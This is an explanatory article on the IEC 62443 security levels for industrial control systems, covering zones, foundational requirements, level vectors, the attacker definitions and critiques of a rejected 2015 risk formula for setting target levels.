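# IEC 62443 security levels: ranking industrial systems by the attacker they must resist

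## Industrial control systems and the IEC 62443 standards

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs a physical process, such as refining oil, treating water or moving trains. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, treats such systems as one kind of operational technology, which is programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world. Operational technology also includes building automation and door-access systems. IEC 62443 is the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Its central scale has four security levels, which rank a system by the attacker it should withstand, from someone who does harm by accident at IEC SL 1 to a well-resourced and highly motivated specialist at IEC SL 4.

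### A small plant

A plant might heat a solvent in a closed tank. A controller, in effect a small rugged computer, reads the temperature and adjusts a steam valve. An operator watches the readings on a screen in the control room and can change the temperature setting or stop the batch. A separate safety system has its own pressure sensor and valve, and it cuts off the steam when the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. A network link carries production figures to the office, where planners use them to order materials.

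Industrial control equipment once ran on each vendor's own technology. Over the past two decades, plants moved to Windows and ordinary internet protocols and connected their control systems to business networks, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from ISAGCA, the cybersecurity alliance of the International Society of Automation (ISA). These changes gave attackers familiar software to study and more ways in. The guide's list of notable attacks includes Stuxnet, which hit uranium enrichment in Iran in 2010; the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid; and TRITON, malware that attacked the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

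An intruder who freezes the operator's screen or stops the safety valve from closing can injure people, while a thief who copies the tank's temperature readings gains little. For this reason IEC (2013), in the introduction to Part 3-3 of the series, ranks availability, plant protection and fast response first among the security goals for a control system, and observes that office security tends to put more emphasis on protecting information. Secrecy still matters, since the solvent recipe may be worth stealing, but it usually ranks lower.

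This ordering changes which defences are acceptable. Many office computers lock users out after several wrong passwords, and the users then have to call the help desk. The same lockout on the operator's screen could leave nobody able to stop the batch. Part 3-3 therefore protects what it calls essential functions, which in this plant are the safety shutdown, the control of the steam valve and the operator's ability to see and steer the process. Access controls must not block these functions, and the functions must keep working if the firewall cuts the plant off from the office. A flood of network traffic must not keep the safety system from acting. Maintenance is also harder. An office can restart its computers overnight to install a security fix, but ISAGCA notes that industrial sites go a long time between maintenance stops and keep components in service far longer than offices keep their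 equipment.

### Who writes the series and who uses it

ISA's committee ISA99 develops IEC 62443 jointly with Working Group 10 of Technical Committee 65 (TC 65) at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in Geneva. ISA99 drafts most of the parts, and both organisations review and adopt them. The ISA and IEC editions are identical except for the foreword and preface. ISA99 first considered using existing office IT standards but concluded that they would not keep an industrial system safe and reliable.

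The series divides the work among several roles. The asset owner is the organisation that owns and operates the plant and accepts its risk. The system integrator is the engineering firm that designs the control system for the site, then installs, configures, tests and hands it over. Product suppliers make the controllers, operator software and firewalls, generally without knowing which plants will use them. A maintenance provider may look after the system later. The asset owner stays accountable, although much of the plant's security depends on choices other companies made before the equipment arrived.

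The first digit of a part's number shows its subject: 1 for general matters, 2 for policies and procedures, 3 for whole systems and 4 for components. *IEC/IEEE 60802 brainstorming* (Proell, 2025) also shows newer groups for industry profiles and evaluation methods. Most of what follows draws on six parts of the series.

Part 1-1 defines the common vocabulary and models. Part 2-1 requires the asset owner to run a security program, meaning the staff, procedures and technology that keep risk down over the plant's life. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment, in which the owner, often with the integrator's help, divides the plant into zones and sets a target security level for each. Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements for a complete control system by level, and Part 4-2 derives from it a matching list for single components such as a controller or a firewall. Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development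 work and requires the supplier, for example, to model the threats to a product and, before releasing it, to deal with the problems found.

The parts vary widely in age, and most are now under revision. *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a presentation by the committee's secretary, lists the work in progress in May 2026. The closing dates for comments in the table come from two project pages of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *IEC 62443-1-1 ED1* and *IEC 62443-4-1 ED2*.

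| Part | Main readers | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Everyone | 2007 (ISA), 2009 (IEC) | Replacement in progress; comments closed 21 March 2025 |
| 2-1 | Asset owners | 2024 | Third edition in progress |
| 3-2 | Asset owners, integrators | 2020 | None on Belliardi's list |
| 3-3 | Suppliers, integrators, asset owners | 2013 | Second edition in progress |
| 4-1 | Product suppliers | 2018 | Second edition in progress; comments closed 12 December 2025 |
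| 4-2 | Product suppliers | 2019 | Second edition in progress |

Part 3-2 seems settled for now, because Singapore Standards eShop's *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026) adopts the 2020 text without change. ISA and IEC aim to update their standards every five years, but Part 3-3, which contains the system requirements for the four security levels, dates from 2013, before both the Ukrainian attack and TRITON.

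European committees are also amending Parts 4-1 and 4-2 separately. The German standards institute DIN says the amendment to Part 4-2 is meant to align it with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The amendment is planned for publication in August 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026).

### Zones and conduits

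The IEC 62443 series divides a site into zones so that a safety valve can be protected more strongly than an office printer. Protecting both equally would either waste resources on the printer or leave the valve dangerously exposed. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels connecting zones.

The solvent plant divides naturally into three zones: the office computers, a control zone containing the controller and the operator's screen, and the safety system. A conduit with a firewall joins the office to the control zone. Another conduit joins the control zone to the safety system, so that the operator can see whether the safety valve is open. Part 3-2 calls for this separation of business, control and safety equipment. It also treats wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices connected through outside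 networks as candidates for their own zones. One example is the laptop that a service engineer plugs into the controller twice a year, because nobody at the plant knows what else it has been connected to in between.

Zones also limit damage. If an office employee opens an infected attachment, the malware still has to get through the firewall to reach the controller, and through a second boundary to reach the safety system. This protection works only if the drawing of zones and conduits matches the real cabling. A forgotten modem on the controller is also a conduit, even if the drawing omits it.

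### The seven foundational requirements

The series sorts its technical requirements into seven groups, the foundational requirements (FRs). In the solvent plant they would mean roughly the following:

- FR 1, identification and authentication control: the operator has to log in, and devices have to prove what they are before they connect.
- FR 2, use control: once logged in, the operator can change the temperature setting but cannot rewrite the controller's program.
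- FR 3, system integrity: nobody can alter the controller's software, or the messages it receives, without detection.
- FR 4, data confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the solvent recipe.
- FR 5, restricted data flow: production figures go out to the office, and office traffic does not wander into the control zone.
- FR 6, timely response to events: the system keeps logs and monitors itself, so that staff notice an intrusion and can act.
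- FR 7, resource availability: the plant keeps running under a flood of traffic, and staff can restore the system from a backup.

The 51 system requirements in the 2013 edition of Part 3-3 are unevenly divided among the groups, with 13 on identification and authentication, eight on availability and only three on confidentiality. The number of requirements is a crude measure of importance, but it fits the priorities in the standard's introduction.

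A zone may need different levels for different groups of requirements, so a single number can describe it badly. The series therefore allows a level vector, a list of seven levels in the order of the foundational requirements. An overview by IEC gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). A zone with this vector needs IEC SL 3 for identification, use control, integrity and availability, but only IEC SL 1 for confidentiality, because it holds little confidential data. A zero means that the zone has no requirement in that group.

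### Target, capability and achieved levels

"This system is IEC SL 2" could refer to the security level the owner wants, the level the supplier's product can provide, or the level in place at the plant. The IEC 62443 series has a separate term for each.

The target level (SL-T) is the level a zone or conduit must reach. It comes from the risk assessment, and the asset owner must approve it. The right target varies between plants because, as ISA (2020) stresses in introducing Part 3-2, plants face different threats and consequences, and their owners tolerate different amounts of risk. If the solvent company chose IEC SL 2 for the control zone and IEC SL 3 for the safety zone, another company with the same tank but with houses next to the fence might reasonably choose higher levels.

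The capability level (SL-C) is the highest security level a product or system can support when configured correctly. The supplier can establish it in a laboratory before the plant exists. The integrator then looks for products whose capability levels match the target levels.

The components of a system often have different capability levels. For example, a new controller might have a capability level of IEC SL 2, while the operator's screen runs on an old computer that cannot give each operator a separate login and reaches only IEC SL 1. The company can keep the computer and add a compensating countermeasure, a measure that stands in for the missing capability, such as a badge reader on the control-room door that records who is at the screen. IEC states that not every component has to meet every requirement, so long as the control system as a whole reaches its target and the designers document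 what they added. Without this allowance, few existing plants could use the standard. However, it also makes the assessment depend less on product tests and more on someone's judgement that the substitute is as good as a login.

The achieved level (SL-A) is the level reached in the installed system. It can fall short of the target even when every product has a sufficient capability level. If the integrator leaves the factory password on the controller, the controller's capability level remains IEC SL 2, but the achieved level for identification is lower.

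Sources differ on how to establish the achieved level. According to the 2013 introduction to Part 3-3, it comes from checking a design for completeness against the list of requirements. ISAGCA describes it as something to measure once the plant is running. The difference matters in practice because a design review cannot find a password that nobody changed. Guidance on protecting systems in operation is also recent. ISA (2025) announced Part 2-2, a technical report on the subject, in December 2025.

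### Security levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers new to security levels often already know another scale from 1 to 4, the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the main standard for functional safety. SILs apply to equipment such as the plant's pressure shutdown, and each SIL is a band of failure probability. For a shutdown function that the plant rarely needs, the probability of failing when needed must be below one in a hundred at SIL 2 and below one in a thousand at SIL 3. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from the failure records of sensors, valves and relays.

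IEC SL 3 specifies a kind of attacker and a set of requirements, but not the rate at which that attacker will succeed. The methods of safety engineering would not readily provide that rate either. Two pressure sensors of the same model seldom wear out in the same hour, so adding a second one greatly reduces the risk from random failure. But an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it in both sensors at once and choose when to do so.

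The two scales nevertheless depend on each other. According to the draft of the new Part 1-1, which Belliardi quotes, a control system cannot count as safe unless it is also secure. A shutdown function may be rated SIL 3 because its valves and sensors have been reliable for years, but that rating assumes it still runs the program the engineers installed. If an intruder can rewrite the program over the network, the rating no longer applies. A separate IEC working group is trying to bridge safety and security requirements, which Belliardi's slide describes as "a challenge by itself", and its framework was still in progress in May 2026.

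## How the standard defines its four security levels

The standard defines each security level in a single line, by the attacker that a zone, system or product should withstand. In the general wording, reproduced in ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, IEC SL 1 is protection against "casual or coincidental violation". From IEC SL 2 upwards, the violation is intentional and the definition describes the attacker by four attributes.

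| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| IEC SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

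ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018) adapts these definitions to each group of foundational requirements, changing the harm but keeping the description of the attacker. For data confidentiality, IEC SL 1 covers eavesdropping and casual exposure, such as a visitor to the solvent plant reading the recipe off an unattended screen, while IEC SL 2 covers someone who goes looking for the recipe. For identification, the levels cover the same attackers trying to get in without logging in properly.

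### What changes at each step

IEC SL 1 requires protection against accidental harm, such as when an operator opens the wrong menu and shuts the steam valve, or when a contractor's laptop floods the control network while searching for a printer. IEC SL 2 adds protection against intentional harm. A typical case would be a former employee who tries an old password out of spite and gives up when it fails.

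All four attributes change between IEC SL 2 and IEC SL 3. The attacker at IEC SL 3 has more sophisticated means, more resources and more motivation, and knows how controllers and industrial protocols work. An attacker at IEC SL 4 has the same means and skills as one at IEC SL 3, but more resources and stronger motivation.

Part 4-2 defines 50 terms, including "attack" and "threat", but none of the four attributes. In ordinary usage, means are the attacker's methods and tools; resources are the money, people, time and computers behind them; skills are what the attacker knows; and motivation is how much effort they will make before giving up. The attributes overlap. If an intruder works on one controller for three months, the time could count as a resource, or the persistence as motivation. Sophisticated means also usually require skill, unless the attacker has bought a finished tool.

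### "Hacktivist" and "nation state"

Suppliers' guides often replace the four attributes with types of attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* puts cybercrime and hackers at IEC SL 2, hacktivists and terrorists at IEC SL 3, and nation states at IEC SL 4. PLCnext, a guide from Phoenix Contact, also puts governments at IEC SL 4, but its IEC SL 3 attackers are experts, including companies, who attack for profit.

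The level definitions in Part 4-2 contain none of these labels. A note to the document's definition of "attack" lists possible outside attackers, from amateur pranksters through organised criminals and international terrorists to hostile governments, but does not assign any of them to a level.

The labels can mislead. A gang that shuts down plants for ransom falls under "cybercrime" in Schneider Electric's table, which suggests IEC SL 2, but the table also lists "hacker group" as the resources for IEC SL 3, so the gang's size suggests the higher level. Phoenix Contact's guide places profit-seeking experts at IEC SL 3. In both guides, the attacker's means also grow between IEC SL 3 and IEC SL 4, from a single attack to a campaign in one and from sophisticated to "highly sophisticated and aggressive" in the other. The standard does not distinguish these two levels by the attacker's means. An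 asset owner who relies on the labels might rule out IEC SL 4 because no government would care about a solvent plant, although a rich and determined criminal group would also fit the definition.

### Where the wording came from

The series has covered security levels since its first part, which ISA's Standards and Practices Board approved for publication in September 2007. That part included a clause on security levels and a model of how to assess, implement and maintain a level over time. It left the technical requirements to a later part.

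In *Security Assurance Levels* (October 2010), James Gilsinn of NIST and Ragnar Schierholz of the engineering company ABB proposed replacing the single level with a vector. Their paper drew on work in the ISA99 committee. They noted that safety engineers had used a single number for almost two decades, but that security is much harder to compress into one number because it has a broader range of applications, consequences and circumstances that can lead to an incident.

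Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security, responded the following month. He found the four definitions reasonable but thought the committee had put off the difficult part, deciding which security controls would stop each kind of attacker. The paper only repeated the definitions for each foundational requirement, so level 2 for data integrity meant protection against manipulation "by someone using simple means". He also thought a vector, though perhaps necessary, took the committee further from the simple number that plant owners wanted.

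The definitions that Peterson quoted were shorter than today's and did not mention skills or motivation. Level 1 was protection against casual or coincidental violation. Levels 2 to 4 were protection against intentional violation using simple means at level 2, sophisticated means at level 3, and sophisticated means with extended resources at level 4.

The committee worked on the levels for almost three more years. A draft of Part 3-3 passed ISA99's ballot in October 2011 by 18 votes to five and drew more than 500 comments, according to ISA Interchange's *Security Standards Committee Completes Ballot*. Its title still referred to "security assurance levels", as did Gilsinn's slides from that December, *ISA-99* (2011). The slides also list a planned document with quantitative metrics for measuring the achieved level, and a working group on security and safety. One of that group's first tasks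 was to complete a method for security assurance levels similar to the one for safety integrity levels, according to Chemical Processing's *ISA99 Plans Working Group on Cyber Security and Safety in Industrial Processes*.

Skills and motivation were probably added to the wording between May 2012 and August 2013. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) quotes the levels from committee slides of May 2012, which mention neither attribute. Part 3-3 appeared in August 2013, with "assurance" dropped from its title. Part 4-2 derives its levels from that edition and includes all four attributes. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) also gives the full wording. The slides could have abbreviated a longer draft, so the date is uncertain.

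The addition made the attackers easier to picture but the scale less regular. In the 2010 wording, the first step changed essentially only the attacker's intent, the second the means, and the third the resources. Since the addition, a single step can change four attributes at once.

### The level vector

Gilsinn and Schierholz's vector survived into the standard. Braband, a railway safety engineer at Siemens, gives (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2) as an example for one zone. In the order of the foundational requirements, this zone needs:

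- IEC SL 4 for identification and authentication
- IEC SL 2 for use control
- IEC SL 3 for system integrity
- IEC SL 1 for data confidentiality
- IEC SL 2 for restricted data flow
- IEC SL 3 for timely response to events
- IEC SL 2 for resource availability

Such a zone might contain a controller that engineers access remotely, where knowing who has logged in matters a great deal but the data is of little interest to anyone.

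With four possible levels in each of seven positions, there are 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 possible vectors, or 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125 if level 0 is included. Braband rejects level 0 for safety-related systems because they should at least withstand accidents and foreseeable misuse.

These vectors are only partially ordered. One vector is at least as strong as another if it is equal or higher in every one of the seven positions:

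a ≥ b if and only if a<sub>i</sub> ≥ b<sub>i</sub> for every i from 1 to 7.

IEC's overview of the series gives the example vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). Braband's vector is higher for identification and response to events but lower for use control and availability, so neither is stronger overall. A product used in both zones would need the higher number in each position, which gives (4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3).

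Most pairs of vectors can't be ranked against each other. Among the 16,383 other vectors with levels from 1 to 4, 431 are stronger than Braband's example and 287 are weaker. The other 15,665, or about 96%, are stronger in some positions and weaker in others. An integrator can still check whether a product meets a target, one position at a time, but often can't use the scale to determine which of two products is more secure.

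Suppliers who want a single number can follow Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, which tells readers to determine the level reached for each requirement and take the lowest. By this rule, a product with Braband's vector is rated IEC SL 1 because of its weak confidentiality, even though its login reaches IEC SL 4. This strict rule protects buyers from a product with one excellent feature and six poor ones. It also restores the simple number that Peterson said owners wanted, but hides the differences that the committee introduced the vector to show.

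### From a level to a list of requirements

Engineers need a target level converted into a list of things to build, and Part 3-3 does this with system requirements (SRs) and requirement enhancements (REs). Each SR states a basic function, and each RE makes an SR stricter. A mapping specifies which levels require each SR and RE.

The first requirement, SR 1.1, covers identifying and authenticating human users, and has three enhancements. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists them as unique identification, multifactor authentication for untrusted networks, and multifactor authentication for all networks. Multifactor authentication means a user proves their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a token. The corresponding component requirement in Part 4-2, CR 1.1, has only two enhancements.

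| Level | SR 1.1, for the whole system | CR 1.1, for a single component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | Identify and authenticate all human users | The same, on every interface that people can use |
| IEC SL 2 | Add unique identification of each user | Add unique identification of each user |
| IEC SL 3 | Add multifactor authentication for untrusted networks | Add multifactor authentication on all interfaces |
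| IEC SL 4 | Add multifactor authentication for all networks | Nothing new |

At IEC SL 1, the operators on a shift in the solvent plant could share one login, because the guidance to CR 1.1 allows several users to have the same identity. At IEC SL 2, each operator needs their own login, so the log shows who changed the temperature setting. At IEC SL 3, a service engineer who connects over the internet also needs a second proof of identity. At IEC SL 4, the operators in the control room also need this second proof.

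SR 1.1 and its enhancements together contribute one item at IEC SL 1, two at IEC SL 2, three at IEC SL 3 and four at IEC SL 4. Other requirements grow less evenly. CR 1.2, which covers the identification of software and devices, requires nothing of a component at IEC SL 1. At IEC SL 2 the component must identify itself to other components, and at IEC SL 3 and IEC SL 4 it must do so uniquely. The requirements for managing accounts (CR 1.3) and identifiers (CR 1.4) are the same at all four levels. The first four component requirements (CR 1.1 to CR 1.4) total three items at IEC SL 1, five at IEC SL 2, and seven at both IEC SL 3 and IEC SL 4.

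IEC SL 4 assumes a richer and more determined attacker than SL 3, but its requirements for logging in to a component are the same. Neighbouring levels can therefore describe different attackers and require the same defence. This is not necessarily a mistake, because once a controller can demand two proofs of identity on every interface, there may be little more to require of the login itself, and the requirements for the system as a whole do increase at SL 4.

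The assignment of requirements to levels rests on judgement. ISA states that Part 4-2 based its assignments on "knowledge and expertise from the team creating this document". That team included Gilsinn and Schierholz, and many of its other members worked for equipment suppliers such as Honeywell, Siemens and Schneider Electric. Their experience is a reasonable basis for a first version, and they probably knew better than anyone what a controller could support. But Part 4-2 cites no trials in which attackers with moderate resources failed against the IEC SL 3 functions and attackers with extended resources succeeded. The committee eventually gave every control a level, which Peterson had found missing in 2010, but it did not show that the controls at a level stop the attacker who defines it.

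### Why the standard specifies functions

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 mostly state what a system or component must be able to do and leave the method open. A supplier can meet the requirement for multifactor authentication with a smart card, a fingerprint reader or a one-time code.

IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the text of Part 3-3, explains this choice in its introduction. The goal is a common minimum set of requirements for progressively stricter levels. Integrators and suppliers design the architecture that meets them and are free to make their own choices, "thus supporting competition and innovation". IEC adds that the document does not contain enough detail to design a complete security architecture.

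Specifying functions rather than particular technologies is practical. Industrial equipment stays in service for so long that a standard prescribing one type of smart card in 2013 would by now be an obstacle. The functions also give the integrator a convenient checklist.

The disadvantage is that a product complies with IEC SL 3 by having the functions listed for that level, even if it can't withstand the attacker described in the level's definition. A controller may offer multifactor authentication and still have a programming error that lets an intruder skip the login. Researchers later found basic flaws in certified devices.

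Part 4-2 partly addresses this problem by requiring suppliers to develop all components under the process in Part 4-1, which includes security testing. This requirement is the same at every security level, so it raises the quality of products in general but does not tie the strength of a login to the attacker it is supposed to stop.

Edward Marszal, president of the engineering firm Kenexis, sees the definitions as little more than an introduction to the requirements. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, he calls them "quite philosophical" and notes that it takes a separate document, Part 3-3, to explain what the levels mean in practice. His own method sets the level by the severity of the worst accident that someone in control of the computers could cause, without using the attacker descriptions. In his examples, a possible single death leads to IEC SL 2, and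 several deaths outside the site lead to IEC SL 4. His article also gives the attacker's motivation at IEC SL 3 as high, while Part 4-2 gives it as moderate. That error leaves resources as the only difference between the top two levels, but it does not affect his method.

### Attackers who fit no level

An attacker's means can be simple or sophisticated, and their skills generic or specific to industrial systems. Their resources can be low, moderate or extended, and their motivation low, moderate or high. These values allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 kinds of intentional attacker. The security levels describe only three of them, and none of the four attributes decreases from one level to the next.

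Many real attackers fit one of the other 33 combinations. Suppose an engineer at the solvent plant learns that she will lose her job. She knows the controller better than anyone, so her skills are specific to industrial systems, and she is furious, so her motivation is high. But her resources are low, because she has no money or helpers, and her means are simple, because she only needs to log in with her own password and change a setting. Her resources and means match IEC SL 2, her skills match IEC SL 3 or IEC SL 4, and her motivation matches only IEC SL 4.

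One could read the attributes as upper limits, so that a level covers every attacker who does not exceed it in any respect. IEC SL 2 then covers one of the 36 kinds, IEC SL 3 covers 16, and IEC SL 4 covers all of them. Protecting against the angry engineer then requires IEC SL 4 because of her motivation alone, which is cautious but possibly wasteful. A second proof of identity would not stop her, since she would have both. Limits on what one person can change would help much more, and the owner could raise the level for use control without raising the other six. The vector can therefore reduce any waste, but the owner has to work out which functions matter against her. The level definitions give no guidance on that or on whether to read the attributes as upper limits.

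Describing attackers on separate scales would avoid some of this. Mayrhofer and colleagues started from the IEC levels when they classified attackers of mobile phones, but used two scales. The first is capability, which ranges from an ordinary user, to a developer who knows the system's internals, to a manufacturer or operator with access to its secret keys. The second is effort, which ranges from the resources of an individual, to those of an organisation, to those of a nation state. The angry engineer, an insider with one person's resources, clearly fits one of the nine combinations. Railway engineers later also scored knowledge and resources separately.

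Separate scales would still leave the terms vague. The standard does not define "moderate resources" in money, people or weeks of work. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, criticise such terms as generic and opaque. They give the example of a teenager who enters hacking competitions and has a few weeks of spare time, free software for taking programs apart, and a Wikipedia-level understanding of Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They think she could break most suppliers' proprietary extensions of Modbus, yet it is unclear whether she is a level 3 or level 4 attacker, and her budget would suggest IEC SL 2. They conclude that an assessment's result can depend more on the auditor's expectations than on the product.

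Exact figures would be hard to defend, however. An attack takes less money and time once someone publishes a tool for it, so a threshold in euros or working days would soon be out of date. Motivation is even harder to quantify because, as Peterson pointed out in 2010, it varies with the target. A supplier testing a controller in a laboratory does not know whether it will end up in a brewery or a power station, or how determined its attackers will be. At that stage, the highest capability level can only mean that the product has the listed functions.

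Wetzels and colleagues also object that the levels are cumulative. A login function that an auditor accepted at IEC SL 1, as protection against accidents, carries over to IEC SL 4, and they doubt that auditors will examine it again more strictly. The objection fully applies to account management, where the requirement is the same at every level. It applies less to human logins, because a product approved at IEC SL 1 must add unique identification and multifactor authentication to reach IEC SL 4. But even there the enhancements add functions without making the text of the basic requirement stricter for more capable attackers.

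The draft European amendment to Part 4-2, which went out for comment in February 2026, addresses some of these objections. It adds acceptance criteria to each requirement, an evaluation method and defined sets of security tests. For the basic login requirement, the evaluator would need a list of all external interfaces and would then check that the component identifies users on each interface that people can use. The result would depend less on the auditor's own expectations. But the criteria for this requirement are the same at all four levels, so the objection to cumulative levels still applies to it.

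The amendment would also redefine a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". IEC SL 3 would then reduce "at minimum the risk" of misuse by its specified attacker, rather than protect against that attacker. The four attributes remain, still without numerical values, as assumptions behind how requirements are assigned to levels.

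## The rejected 2015 formula for setting a target level

A version of Part 3-2, the part on risk assessment, tried to tie security levels to risk reduction long before the European amendment. It was sent out in August 2015 and included an example formula that turned an assessor's two scores for a threat into a target level from 0 to 4.

Owners needed such a method because they had a definition of each level and a list of its requirements, but no agreed way to choose a level based on a threat such as someone overheating a tank. Dale Peterson's *Zones and Conduits* (2013) criticised an earlier draft for this gap. That draft required owners to list threats, calculate the remaining risk and compare it with a tolerable risk, but it did not explain how. An annex on estimating the frequency of threats was still to come.

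### How the formula worked

The formula came at step 6 of a 12-step process, which Braband sets out in his critique of the draft. The assessor first lists threats and vulnerabilities, then scores each threat as if no countermeasures existed. Likelihood (L) is 1 for remote, 2 for unlikely, 3 for possible, 4 for likely and 5 for certain. Impact (I) is 1 for trivial, 2 for minor, 3 for moderate, 4 for major and 5 for critical. Multiplying the two scores gives the risk, and dividing the risk by a tolerable risk of 4 gives the cyber security risk reduction factor (CRRF):

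R = L × I

CRRF = R / 4

SL-T = min{4, ⌊CRRF − 1/4⌋}

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the minimum caps the target at 4. Subtracting 1/4 ensures that a risk exactly equal to the tolerable risk needs no protection. Without the subtraction, R = 4 would already give IEC SL 1.

Suppose the owner of the solvent plant rates an attack on the steam valve as likely (4) and an exploding tank as critical (5). Then R = 4 × 5 = 20 and the CRRF is 5. Subtracting 1/4 leaves 4.75, which rounds down to IEC SL 4. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a tolerable risk of 5.

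| Risk R | Example (L × I) | CRRF | CRRF − 1/4 | Target level | Target level if the tolerable risk is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 × 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 × 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 6.25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, eight give level 0, six give IEC SL 1, five give IEC SL 2, three give IEC SL 3, and three give IEC SL 4.

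### The tolerable risk

Braband objects that the drafters gave no reason for choosing 4 as the tolerable risk. Raising it to 5 lowers twelve of the 25 pairs by one level. The exploding tank falls from IEC SL 4 to IEC SL 3, so the operators in the control room no longer need a second proof of identity. The formula also gives level 0 to a risk of 6, even though that exceeds the tolerable risk, because the correction of 1/4 only suits a tolerable risk of 4. Changing the correction to 1/5 would fix this error but leave the tank at IEC SL 3.

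Somebody has to choose a threshold in every method of this kind. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, accepts that this is true even of the fully quantitative methods he prefers. But those methods express the threshold in real units, such as the amount of money a company could stand to lose with a probability of 10%. A tolerable risk of 4 has no units, so the solvent company can't compare it with the limits it already sets for fires and injuries. Such limits may not exist for attacks. Primatech's *How Should Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Be Performed?*, which summarises an article by the process-safety specialist Paul Baybutt, lists the lack of meaningful tolerance criteria for security risks as one of the draft's problems.

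### Multiplying ranks

The scores rank the categories but don't measure the distance between them, and nobody had shown that a critical impact is five times as bad as a trivial one. Braband asks what B × C would mean if the categories were labelled with letters instead of numbers.

Engineers often multiply such scores, but the numbering can decide which threat ranks as the larger risk. Krisper lists several numberings for five categories, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the categories in the same order. Suppose the solvent plant faces two threats: an infection that spoils a batch, which is possible but minor, and an attack that blows up the tank, which is critical but remote.

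| Threat | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Scores 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled batch (possible, minor) | 3 × 2 = 6, IEC SL 1 | 4 × 2 = 8, IEC SL 1 |
| Exploded tank (remote, critical) | 1 × 5 = 5, IEC SL 1 | 1 × 16 = 16, IEC SL 3 |

The spoiled batch is the larger risk under the first numbering, but the explosion is twice as large a risk as the spoiled batch under the second. Adjusting the tolerable risk changes the levels but can't determine which threat is worse.

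The drafters could just as easily have added the scores. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) reproduces a common matrix that adds scores from 0 to 4, based on ISO 27005, a standard for managing information security risk. In that matrix the spoiled batch gets 3 and the explosion gets 4, the reverse of the draft's order. Addition is correct if each category is, say, ten times the one below it, because multiplying such quantities means adding their ranks. The drafters did not specify how far apart their categories were, so neither adding nor multiplying is better justified.

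This objection seems to me decisive against the arithmetic, though the critics disagree about the remedy.

Krisper would replace the ranks with estimated frequencies and losses, including their uncertainty. Braband doubts that anyone can estimate such frequencies for attacks. Targeted attacks do not happen at random, and a newly discovered flaw can suddenly invalidate an assessment, so past incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks will occur.

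### One number for seven requirements

The formula produces one number for each threat, but a zone's target is a vector of seven levels. If the solvent company used its 4 for all seven, the zone would need IEC SL 4 for confidentiality even though nobody is interested in its temperature readings. Braband adds that encrypting all the data in a safety system can complicate testing and maintenance.

The drafters could have fixed this fault fairly easily, for example by telling the assessor to apply the result only to the groups of requirements that are relevant to the threat, but they gave no such rule.

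### Risk reduction and attacker type

Better arithmetic would not resolve Braband's remaining objection. Elsewhere in the series a level describes an attacker, whereas the formula treats it as an amount of risk reduction, and the drafters did not explain how the two were related. They can come apart in both directions:

- A well-funded, highly motivated specialist could explode the tank, but the owner considers the attack remote. R = 1 × 5 = 5, which gives IEC SL 1, the level for accidents.
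- A contractor's infected laptop could cause the same explosion by accident, and the owner considers this likely. R = 4 × 5 = 20, which gives IEC SL 4, the level for the specialist.

The first result is defensible as a sensible use of money, since the owner expects no such attack. But an integrator who reads "IEC SL 1" on the drawing learns nothing about the attacker the owner had in mind. In the second case, the company pays for defences against a specialist when it mainly needs to control which laptops people plug in.

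The term "risk reduction factor" comes from safety engineering, where it has a measurable meaning. A SIL 3 shutdown function reduces the risk by a factor of more than 1,000. The CRRF, by contrast, is a ratio of ranks, and its largest possible value is 25 / 4 = 6.25.

### The vote and later defences

The draft failed its vote and the committee had to restart the work, according to Braband's 2017 paper. He thinks it failed mainly because it fit poorly with the rest of the series and had a weak theoretical basis. Braband was a critic of the draft, but his explanation matches the faults visible in the formula. DIN lists a new draft for vote from 2018, and the edition published in 2020 lets the owner choose the method.

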